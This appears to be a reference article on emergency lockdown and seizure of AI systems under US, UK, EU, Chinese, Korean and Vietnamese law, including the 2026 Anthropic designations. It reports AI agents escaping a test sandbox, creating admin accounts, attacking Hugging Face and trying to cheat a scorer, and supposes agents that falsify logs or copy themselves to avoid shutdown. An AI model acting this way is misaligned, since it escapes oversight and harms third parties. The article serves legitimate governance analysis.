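# Emergency lockdown and seizure of AI systems by governments and international bodies

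## What it means to lock down or seize an AI system

In an emergency lockdown, a public authority stops an artificial intelligence (AI) system from running; in an emergency seizure, it takes possession of the system and the equipment behind it. Officials take these steps when they judge that waiting for the ordinary procedure would be too dangerous. Both work through an emergency order, a binding instruction that takes effect immediately, before the usual findings, hearings or court proceedings are complete. Governments have long given such orders to airlines, banks and factories, but giving them to AI companies is new. National authorities mostly have to rely on powers that legislatures wrote for other dangers. No international body can currently seize an AI facility, and the only international material to draw on is draft texts and precedents from fields such as nuclear energy.

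Most of the recent proposals address the danger of loss of control, in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous AI system. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University, distinguishes this from misuse by a person and from ordinary breakdown, because in those two cases an authority can order an owner to act. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), no single device can shut down a strong AI system, because it runs across many computers and a company can only turn off individual servers. Public debate nonetheless usually calls the remedy a "kill switch". It therefore helps to begin with what an authority could physically or legally take control of.

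### What there is to take hold of

Developers train a modern AI model by running a very large computation that adjusts billions of numbers, called model weights, until the model performs well. The weights and the model's architecture, which is the layout of the calculation that uses them, make up the working model. Anyone with access to the weights can copy them like any other computer file.

Stored model weights do nothing until chips run new input through them to produce an output, a process called inference. The output may be a chatbot's answer or a command to another computer from an AI agent, which is a model that software allows to work through a task over many steps. Inference takes specialized chips in a data center with power, cooling and a network connection. An agent that acts on outside systems also needs accounts and credentials, meaning the passwords, keys and tokens that let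 it in. The staff know which copies of the weights exist, where they are running and what else will break if somebody turns them off, and an authority can seize the chips without learning any of this.

The developer is the company that trains a model, the deployer puts it to use, and the operator runs the data center. A single firm can fill all of these roles, but at the largest sites several firms tend to own different parts. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* covers the data center in Abilene, Texas, that serves OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. It lists the cloud company Oracle as the owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user, and puts the capital cost at about $31 billion. TechSpot reports that Crusoe, a data center builder, and the investment firm Blue Owl raised $15 billion in debt and equity for the buildings. According to Asplund's *Unmentioned Stargate partner*, Crusoe co-owns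 the site and leases it to Oracle. Officials ordered to seize the data center would be dealing with a landlord, a chip owner, several lenders, and a tenant whose model weights are on the machines.

Smaller deployments can be harder still. Colgan and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a mid-sized firm licenses the weights of a leading model, trains them further for commercial hacking work, and runs the resulting agent on leased capacity in a shared data center. The agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities, while giving the firm false logs. The developer's license governs what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no way to switch the agent off, so an order to the developer would not stop it. Such cases could arise in many places, because running a model takes far less computing power than training one. The sites that could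 run a dangerous model are therefore more numerous, smaller and less visible than those that could have produced it.

An order to lock down or seize an AI system has to reach whoever has technical control at a given level, from the chips up to the network. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls this party the "intervention owner". Despite the name, the intervention owner need not have developed the system or own any part of it.

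### Four degrees of control

The word "shutdown" covers acts that differ considerably in law. This section distinguishes four, from the least restrictive to the most.

A restriction order limits who may use a system or what it may do, but leaves it running. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to block foreign nationals from using two of them. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts that the restriction had the effect of a full stop because the company could not sort its users by nationality and withdrew both models from everyone.

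A lockdown stops a system or facility from operating while its owner keeps possession. For example, when the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, airlines kept and maintained their planes but could not fly passengers in them. California's government proposed a similar power over AI models in November 2026. The state does not have such a power now, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

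In a seizure, the authority goes further and temporarily takes possession or management of the weights, hardware or site. In April 1952 President Harry Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills to keep a strike from halting production during the Korean War. The secretary called on the companies' own presidents to manage the mills for the government, and the companies got the mills back after the Supreme Court held the order unlawful that June. Many state emergency laws also let a governor "commandeer private property" once an emergency has been declared, according to the Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, though legislators wrote them with floods, fires and enemy attacks in mind.

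Nationalization is the transfer of a company or its assets to state ownership, with no date set in law for their return. Britain nationalized its coal mines on January 1, 1947, under an act of Parliament that compensated the owners. A later government sold the industry in 1994.

| Degree | Who keeps possession | Who runs the system | Whether the act can be undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction order | The owner | The owner, within the limits | Yes, by lifting the order |
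| Lockdown | The owner | Nobody | Yes, by a restart, though the lost business stays lost |
| Seizure | The authority, for a time | The authority, or the owner's managers under its direction | Yes for buildings and chips, doubtful for weights that officials have copied |
| Nationalization | The state | The state, or a body it sets up | Only by a new transfer of ownership |

Each column matters to a court. A state usually has to pay for property it takes into its possession, but often not for forbidding a dangerous use of that property. Whoever runs the system gives the instructions and is the obvious party to blame for what follows. Reversibility affects how much checking can wait, because a hearing afterwards is a tolerable substitute for one beforehand only if the judge can still restore the earlier position.

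Truman seized the steel mills to keep them running, a purpose that is easy to miss in discussions of kill switches. A government might likewise seize an AI system to keep it running for hospitals or power companies that depend on it, or to use the system's abilities itself. Because seizure can give the state a capability that a lockdown would deny to everyone while it lasted, seizure seems to merit closer control, even when the immediate danger is the same.

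Lockdowns vary in breadth as well as degree. An authority can lock down a single chip or an entire data center, and Feldgoise and colleagues warn that broader interventions may cause more collateral disruption. Cutting off an entire shared facility, for example, affects many more bystanders than cutting off one of its customers.

### Why a copied model differs from a seized factory

When a government seizes a steel mill, the owner no longer has it. Model weights can be copied, so a government that seizes a file of them may leave other copies with the developer, a licensee, a thief or an escaped AI agent. Holding one copy does not establish whether others exist.

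The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) stresses that nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, since anyone can download the weights and then store, modify and run them on their own machines. The same report puts the best closed models less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks. That gap suggests that an order meant to keep a capability out of the world would delay its arrival by months. The gap matters much less if the order is meant to halt one particular group of agents in the middle of an attack, because those agents depend on particular chips and credentials, which an authority can target.

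Even so, copies of a closed model can be out of reach. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* reports that the Californian officials behind the November proposal concede it is hard to disable models already deployed on independent outside servers. Colgan and colleagues add that cutting the power is unlikely to work if a system facing shutdown can re-establish itself on other computers faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

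A nuclear reactor goes on producing heat after it shuts down, so trained people have to stay and cool it. An AI model stops without physical damage, and its owner can restart it later from the same file. A lockdown is therefore unusually easy to reverse technically, though it harms the people who were relying on the system. Seizure is harder to reverse for an AI model than for a reactor. Officials can return the disks, but if they have copied the weights, the owner has lost exclusive control of its most valuable secret and has to trust that they kept no copies.

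### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, chiefly a research model that it never meant to release. It had switched off some safeguards and confined the agents to isolated test environments. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, agents exploited a flaw in an internal software server from July 8 to reach the open internet, found exposed passwords there, and between July 11 and 13 broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to a parallel account by researchers from two AI safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’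 behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could cheat it. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on July 16. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on July 19, connected it to Hugging Face on July 20, and told the public on July 21.

The METR account has limits as evidence. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at July 7 to 13. They relied on company staff to collect the data and accepted that OpenAI could redact non-public information, although they state that every important redaction is marked. Neither report comes from a public authority with the power to demand documents.

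No government ordered a halt in those two weeks. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its side without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI shut down the agents. This is some evidence that companies can contain their own accidents, but OpenAI's handling of earlier warnings weakens it. On June 27 a monitoring tool had flagged odd network activity, which OpenAI's on-call staff traced to the same type of test. They advised that there was no need to stop the run. On July 5 the company found that somebody had taken administrator-level control of the internal server. It took the server offline and repaired it, and the tests resumed on July 7. OpenAI says that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

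A public power might not have changed much, though, because until July 20 even an official with unlimited authority to stop the responsible system would not have known which company to call.

The clean-up is also rare evidence of how hard it is to find every copy of a model, even for an owner working on its own premises with full cooperation. On July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. By July 23, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of models and locked down the weights. On July 29, they found another checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) from the same family still in light use. By then, OpenAI had also stopped training and inference for models derived from the first one. An order to lock down a model would likewise have to specify whether it covers derived models.

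OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a "warning shot". Within days, two members of the House responded by introducing the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut a system down. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) notes that such a law would still depend on private firms cooperating. The bill also excludes incidents inside structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out, but the July breach began inside a test of an unreleased model. In late November the bill was still in committee.

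### Who may order it, under what limits, and who answers

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, argues that the language of switches makes a problem of institutional design look like an engineering problem. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier and Klaassen, 2026) likewise finds it unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. The rules for any power to lock down or seize an AI system have to settle these three questions.

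The first question is who may order a lockdown or seizure. A minister, a governor, a court or an international body could hold that power, but the knowledge needed to use it well will often be inside the company. A lack of legal authority may also be the smaller problem. Perez had two language models code about 1,400 recorded incidents of AI harm, and they found no stop in roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 he retained. Where a stop was possible but did not happen, informational and economic harms mostly lacked a legal or institutional means of stopping them, while cases involving agents mostly lacked the technical capacity. The proportions deserve some caution because models coded the reports, but they are some evidence that a statute naming the right official would not be enough.

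The second question is what limits apply, including the trigger, which is the event or finding that the law requires before anyone may give the order. The Cato Institute wants objective, verifiable findings, and would not let a laboratory's internal warning suffice without independent scrutiny. In July, that rule could have delayed a justified order by nine days, because the evidence on July 20 consisted of the two companies' own records and the outside researchers did not arrive at OpenAI until July 29. A strict trigger does protect companies from a panicked official. If the law sets a looser one, it has to protect them after the order is given, through time limits and prompt review by a court.

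The third question is who is responsible for the result. An order can fail, come too late, or prove mistaken after cutting off thousands of uninvolved users. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam and found binding duties about stopping in only seven. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve, or when the system may run again. Seizure adds a further difficulty because the system may keep running, and someone must then be responsible for what it does under official direction.

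## The powers national governments already have

Congress has passed no law for stopping or seizing an AI system. American officials would have to rely on statutes about wars, strikes, foreign assets and nuclear reactors, and British ministers would have to use a general law on civil emergencies. The European Union (EU), China, South Korea and Vietnam have AI laws that let an authority order some kind of halt, mostly by taking a product or service off the market. None of these powers includes seizing weights or hardware.

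### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the president could direct private industry toward national defense. The president can use its main compulsory powers, which are in Title I, without a declared emergency, and only has to judge that an order is necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense. Congress has since widened that term to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure.

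Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, separates two kinds of compulsion. The US government can move its own order to the front of a company's queue, which agencies do regularly, including for software. It can also make a company accept a contract it does not want, and allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions the president thinks necessary. The government used the allocation power to ration aluminum and copper during the Korean War but has barely used it since, so courts have hardly tested its limits.

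Whether Title I applies to an AI model depends on what the government demands. It most clearly covers a demand for faster access to a model the company already sells. A demand for the same model without the company's usage restrictions, which the Pentagon threatened to make of Anthropic in February 2026, is contestable because the two sides can disagree about whether the restrictions are part of the product. A demand that the company retrain the model looks much more like an order for something new, and Commerce Department regulations normally allow a company to refuse an order for an item it does not supply. Rozenshtein thinks the broad allocation language arguably favors the government on usage restrictions, but he is more doubtful about retraining.

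Title I might even authorize a lockdown, which is an order to produce nothing. The Commerce regulations say that an allocation directive can, for example, order a company to stop or reduce production of an item or not to use selected facilities. In October 1942 the War Production Board, acting under an earlier statute with similar wording, closed the country's nonessential gold mines so that the miners would move to copper and other metals the military needed. But the board was dealing with a shortage, and the regulations reserve allocation for cases in which the government cannot otherwise meet defense needs without severe disruption. Officials who wanted to stop a dangerous model would have to argue that its chips were needed for something else, or that stopping it in itself promotes the national defense. The statute's wording can support the second argument, but a court might still be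 unwilling to turn a power over scarce goods into a general power to close businesses, particularly under the major questions doctrine, by which judges refuse to read vast powers into ambiguous text. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court had just used that doctrine to strike down the core of the administration's emergency tariffs.

Title I of the Defense Production Act gives no power to seize a company. The 1950 act included a power to requisition property, in Title II, but Congress let it expire at the first renewal in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. An owner who willfully disobeys a Title I order keeps the company but risks a fine of up to $10,000 and a year in prison.

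Most of the DPA lapses unless Congress keeps renewing it. Section 2004 of H.R. 6500, a stopgap spending bill, moves the DPA's end date from September 30 to December 11, 2026, according to the text on GovInfo. The president signed the bill on September 2, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). The DPA was therefore still in force on October 22, when President Trump invoked its financing powers for oil production, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*. Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’* reports that Congress had still not agreed on spending totals for the year in early December. At that point, a separate bill to extend the DPA for five years was not yet law.

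A lapse in the Defense Production Act would suspend only some of the government's powers. Agencies could not issue new priority-rated contracts until Congress acted, but they could arguably keep placing orders under rated contracts they had already awarded, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. Such a lapse began in October 2025 and ended in November. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) also lists four provisions that have no end date. One of them (50 U.S.C. 4565) lets the president block or unwind a foreign buyer's purchase of an American company, so the president could still force such a buyer to sell even if Title I lapsed.

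### Plant seizure, communications and sanctions

Section 18 of the Military Selective Service Act (50 U.S.C. 3816) comes closer to allowing the government to seize an AI company. It is still in force, although the government's authority to draft people under the act ended in 1973. The section lets the president order a plant, mine or other facility to supply articles or materials whose purchase Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces or the atomic energy program. If the operator refuses or fails to deliver, the president may take immediate possession of the facility and have a government agency run it, for fair and just compensation.

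Those steps suit a munitions plant. To apply them to AI, a government lawyer would have to show that access to a model, which companies usually sell as a service, is an "article" or a "material", that Congress had authorized its purchase exclusively for the armed forces, and that the company had failed to fill the order. The agency could then run the facility only to produce what the government requires. A strained reading of the clause might support taking over a data center to get a military model from an unwilling developer. The clause would not help an official who wants to stop a system, because it applies only when a company fails to deliver, and a company whose AI agents are attacking hospitals may have delivered everything it promised.

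Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 (47 U.S.C. 606) does allow closure. The president may close radio stations, remove their equipment or put them under a government department after proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a public peril or disaster, or some other national emergency. The power over wire communication, which matters far more to a data center, requires a proclaimed state or threat of war. It ends at most six months after the war or threat does, and the section lets Congress end it sooner by concurrent resolution. Congress's power to do so is doubtful, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot override the executive by resolutions that never go to the president for signature.

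The Communications Act defines wire communication to include the facilities and services incidental to a transmission. That definition plausibly covers a data center's fiber links and network equipment, but it fits the chips that compute an answer much less easily, because computing is not transmitting. In a real threat of war, a president could therefore probably use section 706 to cut a data center off from the outside world, though the machines inside would keep running. That might be enough to stop agents that can do harm only by reaching other people's computers. But an accident at an American laboratory, with no hostile state behind it, would be hard to classify as a threat of war.

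The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 underlies most American sanctions. It applies when the president declares a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States. The president may then freeze property in which a foreign country or national has an interest, or forbid dealings in it. The owner keeps title to frozen property. The president may confiscate property only during armed hostilities or after an attack by foreigners, and only from foreign persons or bodies that took part in or supported the hostilities or attack.

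IEEPA would be useful against a foreign group renting American chips, or against foreign buyers of a dangerous model. It would be harder to use after a loss of control at a domestic developer, which has no obvious foreign source. The act also bars the president from regulating trade in "informational materials", and federal judges relied partly on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked restrictions on the video app TikTok. A developer could argue that a model's weights are information because they are a file of numbers. The exemption does not cover some items already under export control, so whether it covers the weights may depend on how the government has classified the model beforehand.

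Prosecutors can also use a more ordinary tool, the search warrant, which lets federal agents seize computers as evidence or as instruments of a crime, sometimes within hours of asking a judge. Perez notes that a June 2026 executive order on AI and security directs the attorney general to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. But a warrant requires probable cause that a crime was committed, and the federal hacking statute mostly punishes intentional access, so a company whose test went wrong may not have committed a crime.

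### Youngstown and a seizure without a statute

A president who found no suitable statute might claim the power to act anyway. The Supreme Court considered such a claim in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), after Truman seized the steel mills.

The steelworkers' union and the companies had failed for months to agree on a new contract, and a federal wage board had failed to settle the dispute. The union called a nationwide strike for April 9, 1952. A few hours before the strike was due to begin, Truman ordered the seizure, saying that a halt in steelmaking would endanger the troops in Korea. He reported the seizure to Congress the next morning, and Congress took no action. Title II of the DPA and the plant-seizure clause of the draft law both let a president take property at the time, but the government admitted that Truman had not met the conditions of either. Its lawyers described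 the DPA procedure as too cumbersome for the crisis.

The Court ruled against Truman six to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that a president's power to issue such an order must come from an act of Congress or the Constitution. No act authorized this seizure, and in 1947 Congress had rejected an amendment that would have allowed one in a labor emergency. The president's role as commander in chief did not allow him to seize private businesses at home to keep a labor dispute from stopping production.

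Later courts have leaned more on the concurring opinion of Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential acts by their relation to what Congress has done:

- When the president acts with the express or implied authorization of Congress, presidential power is at its greatest, and anyone who challenges the act carries a heavy burden.
- When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, there is a "zone of twilight" in which the outcome depends on events more than on abstract theory.
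- When the president acts against the express or implied will of Congress, power is at its "lowest ebb", and the act stands only if the Constitution gives the president alone control of the matter.

Jackson put the steel seizure at the lowest ebb, because Congress had already legislated on taking property and Truman had not followed its procedures.

A company resisting an AI seizure would argue that Congress has declined to give the president this power, as it had when Truman seized the steel mills. Congress let the general requisition power expire in 1953, kept plant seizure only for unfilled military orders, and limited the closure of wire facilities to war. When it wanted a takeover power for nuclear reactors, it wrote one. The government would answer that none of these laws concerns a computer system that nobody controls, and that Congress did not refuse a power by failing to foresee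 the danger that would require it. It could cite Justice Tom Clark, who voted against Truman only because Congress had laid down procedures for the crisis. Clark thought that without such procedures, the president's power to act depends on how grave the situation is.

The likely answer depends on what the government does and why. Taking over a data center for months to keep a useful model running closely resembles the steel case and would probably fail. Briefly locking down servers that AI agents are using to attack hospitals looks more like the twilight zone, and a judge would be reluctant to order the servers switched back on. That could change if Congress voted down one of the shutdown bills now before it, because a court might treat that vote as it treated the vote of 1947.

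Timing also limits how much protection *Youngstown* offers. The case moved very fast but still took 55 days from Truman's order to the final judgment. The first injunction came after three weeks, and an appeals court suspended it the same day. A lockdown of an AI system could be over in less than 55 days, and seized weights could be copied in that time, which no ruling can undo.

### The Atomic Energy Act as a model

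Congress provided for the takeover of dangerous nuclear plants in two sections of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Both are still in force, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission now holds the power.

Once Congress declares a war or national emergency, Section 108 (42 U.S.C. 2138) lets the Commission suspend licenses, order the recapture of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and send its people into a licensed plant to recover the material or run the plant. The Commission must find each step necessary to the common defense and security. The owner gets just compensation for any damage that the recapture or operation causes.

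Section 186 (42 U.S.C. 2236) requires no declaration by Congress. It lets the Commission revoke a license, for example for false statements or for breaking the Commission's rules, and a licensee is normally entitled to notice and a chance to comply first. But if the Commission finds that a case is extremely important to national defense or to public health and safety, it may recapture the material or enter and operate the facility before any of those procedures. It must pay for the use of the facility. Section 188 lets the Commission keep a plant running after revoking its license if the public needs the power.

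These sections settle most of the questions that the other American statutes leave open. They name one expert body, require a specific finding, allow action before a hearing, separate recovering the dangerous material from operating the plant, and require that the owner be compensated. The Commission also has milder options, such as ordering a shutdown. It did this in March 1987 at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The owner kept the plant and restarted it in 1989.

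The nuclear approach depends on licensing, however. The Commission knows who holds nuclear material, how much they hold and where, because the law requires permission to have it, and its inspectors already know the plants. No American authority licenses AI developers, and according to Perez, the June 2026 executive order expressly declines to authorize mandatory licensing of new models. Recapturing model weights would also be less effective than recapturing plutonium, because other copies of the weights may exist, whereas inspectors can weigh plutonium to account for it. A similar law would be more useful for controlling data centers and chips, which officials can count, than the models themselves.

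### The United Kingdom's emergency regulations

Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 gives British ministers a much wider power than any of the American statutes. In an emergency the monarch, on ministers' advice, can make temporary regulations, and a senior minister can make them alone if going through the monarch would cause serious delay. The regulations can do almost anything an act of Parliament could. The 2004 act specifically allows them to provide for requisitioning, confiscating or destroying property, "with or without compensation".

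The act defines an emergency broadly. The definition covers any event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment in part of the country, as well as war or terrorism that threatens national security. Damage to human welfare includes loss of life and disruption of energy supplies, communications or health services. A group of AI agents breaking into hospitals and utilities would very probably qualify. A model that is only capable of such attacks might not, because the emergency must be happening, have happened or be about to happen. Ministers must also show that the need is urgent and that existing law is too slow or too weak to rely on.

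Given those findings, regulations could order a data center to stop, send officials in to run it, or have copies of a model destroyed. Each provision must be proportionate and compatible with the European Convention on Human Rights, and any new offense can carry no more than three months in prison. The regulations lapse seven days after ministers lay them before Parliament unless both houses approve them. Even with approval, they lapse after 30 days, though ministers can make new ones.

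These checks mostly apply after ministers have acted, which is sensible if the danger is real. They are untested, since ministers did not use Part 2 even during the Covid-19 pandemic and relied on other legislation. The act also applies only within the UK. Requisitioning a British data center would not stop a model running on chips in Texas, and a minister could only block or restrict that model's use in Britain.

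The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would have regulated larger data centers and let a minister give regulated firms binding directions on national security grounds. Such a direction would be quicker and narrower than emergency regulations, but it is meant to protect networks, so officials would have to present an AI danger as a cyber threat.

### What the AI laws add

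Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments, including statutes, treaties, technical standards and companies' own frameworks, and counted three kinds of stop provision: a public authority's power to order a halt, a private party's duty to carry one out, and a requirement to build in the ability to halt. These are the seven laws that make at least one of them binding.

| Law | Who may order the stop, or must make it | What sets it off |
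|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | The European Commission for general-purpose models; national authorities and deployers for AI systems | A risk or a breach of the act |
| California AI Transparency Act (2024) | The provider, which must revoke a licensee's license within 96 hours | The licensee has altered the system so that it cannot label its output as AI-made |
| China, generative AI measures (2023) | Regulators | The provider refuses to correct a breach, or the circumstances are serious |
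| China, human-like AI measures (2026) | The provider; regulators | A major security threat; a refusal to correct |
| South Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to people's lives or bodies |
| South Korea, Framework Act on AI (2026) | The Minister of Science and ICT | A breach of safety duties, after an investigation |
| Vietnam, Law on AI (2025) | Developers and providers; state agencies | A serious incident |

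The count is generous. For example, it includes a California law under which a labeling failure ends one customer's right to use a system, while the system keeps running everywhere else. The newer California and New York laws on frontier models address the right danger, since they require developers to report cases in which a model deceives them to escape their controls. But neither law gives the office that receives the reports any authority to intervene, and New York's doesn't take effect until January 2027.

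#### The European Union

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model, the kind that underlies ChatGPT or Claude, to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2, 2026. Before acting, it can demand documents, evaluate the model, with access to the source code if necessary, and open a structured dialogue with the provider. The measure is formally a request, but Perez explains that it is binding in practice because a provider that ignores it faces a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

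This power over the largest developers is probably the strongest in any AI law. The Commission can make a company stop offering a model to Europeans, but it has no authority to enter a data center, take the weights or switch anything off. Article 93 also has no separate emergency procedure, and it would probably not cover a research model that a company never put on the market, like the main one in the July 2026 incident.

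National authorities have a parallel power over AI systems, as distinct from the models inside them. They can order an operator to fix, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules, with a deadline of at most fifteen working days, and must step in themselves if the operator does not act. Recall can include disabling a system already in use, so authorities can stop a running system this way, though slowly. Private parties control the faster ways to stop one. High-risk systems must have a "stop" button or something similar for the person overseeing them, but no public authority may press it. A deployer that has reason to think its system presents a risk must suspend its use. The EU has postponed the duties on high-risk systems until December 2027.

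#### China

China wrote its AI rules mainly to control content, and their provisions for stopping AI services reflect that purpose. Under the 2023 measures on generative AI, a provider that finds illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it and correct the model. Regulators can suspend the service if the provider refuses to correct a breach or the circumstances are serious. The measures on human-like AI services, in effect since July 15, 2026, go somewhat further by requiring a provider that discovers a major security threat to limit functions or stop the service, and to keep the relevant records.

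China's general emergency laws are much stronger. Under the Emergency Response Law, revised in 2024, governments from the county level up may requisition equipment, facilities and premises to deal with an emergency. They must return the property afterwards and pay fair compensation for its use, damage or loss. The Cybersecurity Law allows temporary restrictions on network communications in a particular area during a major security incident, with the approval of the State Council, the country's cabinet. The February 2025 revision of the national emergency plan includes AI security among the risks that officials should prepare for. None of these provisions describes how to take over an AI system, but officials would have a legal basis for requisitioning a data center's servers if the event counted as an emergency under the law.

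#### South Korea and Vietnam

South Korea has the only law in the survey under which an official can request the emergency shutdown of a running system because people are in imminent danger. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the minister can only recommend that companies adopt a shutdown function. The head of any central agency may make the request, and it can go to a developer, a provider or even a user, so nobody in particular has to be ready to make it. Perez doubts that the arrangement could handle an emergency. The country's newer AI act funds research into how such a shutdown might work.

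Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, comes closest to fully dividing emergency duties between companies and the state. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. State agencies can also order a suspension without waiting for the company to fail to act. Systems that were already running when the law took effect have at least a year to comply, but the authority can ask for their suspension if it finds they risk serious harm. Under most of the other laws, someone must first prove a breach, or the company decides whether the danger is serious enough to act on.

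#### Coordination, preservation and restart

Perez finds gaps in all seven laws in how a halt is coordinated and confirmed. When several firms run different parts of an agent, stopping one part can leave the others working. The EU act comes closest to covering several firms at once, but it mostly specifies whom each firm must notify. It does not specify who acts first or require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped. The United States also has no lead agency. The June executive order divides AI security work among five senior officials and puts none of them in charge.

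No AI instrument in force covers the servers that run an agent, the chips in them or their power supply. This finding depends on the survey's scope, which excludes general emergency laws. British emergency regulations or a Chinese requisition could reach all three. American law gives the government less authority, even with older statutes included. Section 706 may reach the network connection, but whether American law reaches the servers, chips or power supply is open to argument.

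Preserving records gets even less attention. The only partial rule is in China's 2026 measures, which require records to be stored when a service stops. Investigators elsewhere depend on companies choosing to keep their logs, and cutting power to a server can destroy them.

None of the seven laws specifies who may allow a stopped system to run again, or on what evidence. A company that obeyed a halt order under any of them would have to negotiate the restart with the officials who issued the order.

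## How the United States used its powers on AI companies in 2026

In 2026 the Trump administration acted twice against Anthropic under statutes that Congress had written for other purposes. In March the Pentagon barred the company's Claude models from defense work because of the limits Anthropic had put on them. In June the Commerce Department restricted two newer Claude models because, in the administration's view, their limits were too easy to get around. Officials seized nothing in either case, but the June order cut off all users worldwide from both newer models within hours.

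### The Pentagon's supply chain designation

Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first leading developer to put its models on classified government networks. Its terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the Pentagon demanded that the company accept "all lawful use," and the company refused. In February officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act to get Claude without those limits. Instead, on February 27, President Trump and Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain.

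Hegseth issued the formal determination on March 3 under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), which lets an agency exclude a supplier whose technology products pose a security risk. He found that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk", that removing it was necessary for national security, and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. The Pentagon's chief information officer then gave the department 180 days to remove every Anthropic product and told contractors not to use them in defense work. The Pentagon also designated the company a supply chain risk under a separate procurement statute, 10 U.S.C. 3252.

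Neither designation required Anthropic to switch anything off. The government was acting as a customer, and Claude kept running for everyone else. But the government is a large enough customer to impose its choice on other companies. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that contractors may have to find out where they use Anthropic products in government work, report it, and stop if the Pentagon tells them to.

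Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts and got opposite results. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in Northern California set aside the designation under section 3252. That section defines a supply chain risk as sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and Lin held that the definition did not cover a company enforcing its contract terms in good faith. She also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy. The court made its injunction permanent, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*.

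On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. FASCSA covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add functions to it, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, and that the company's motives did not matter because the statute concerns what a supplier does to a product. Katsas relied on Claude's past refusals of tasks from government users, and on a dispute over whether the contract allowed its use in a military operation abroad. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, he thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defense system relying on Claude might "fail to engage". He rejected the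 retaliation claim because, in his view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and that the majority's reading required any contractor to accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated a security threat. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer also finds the factual basis thin. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after deployment, and Anthropic had since resolved the refusals. The majority considered it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

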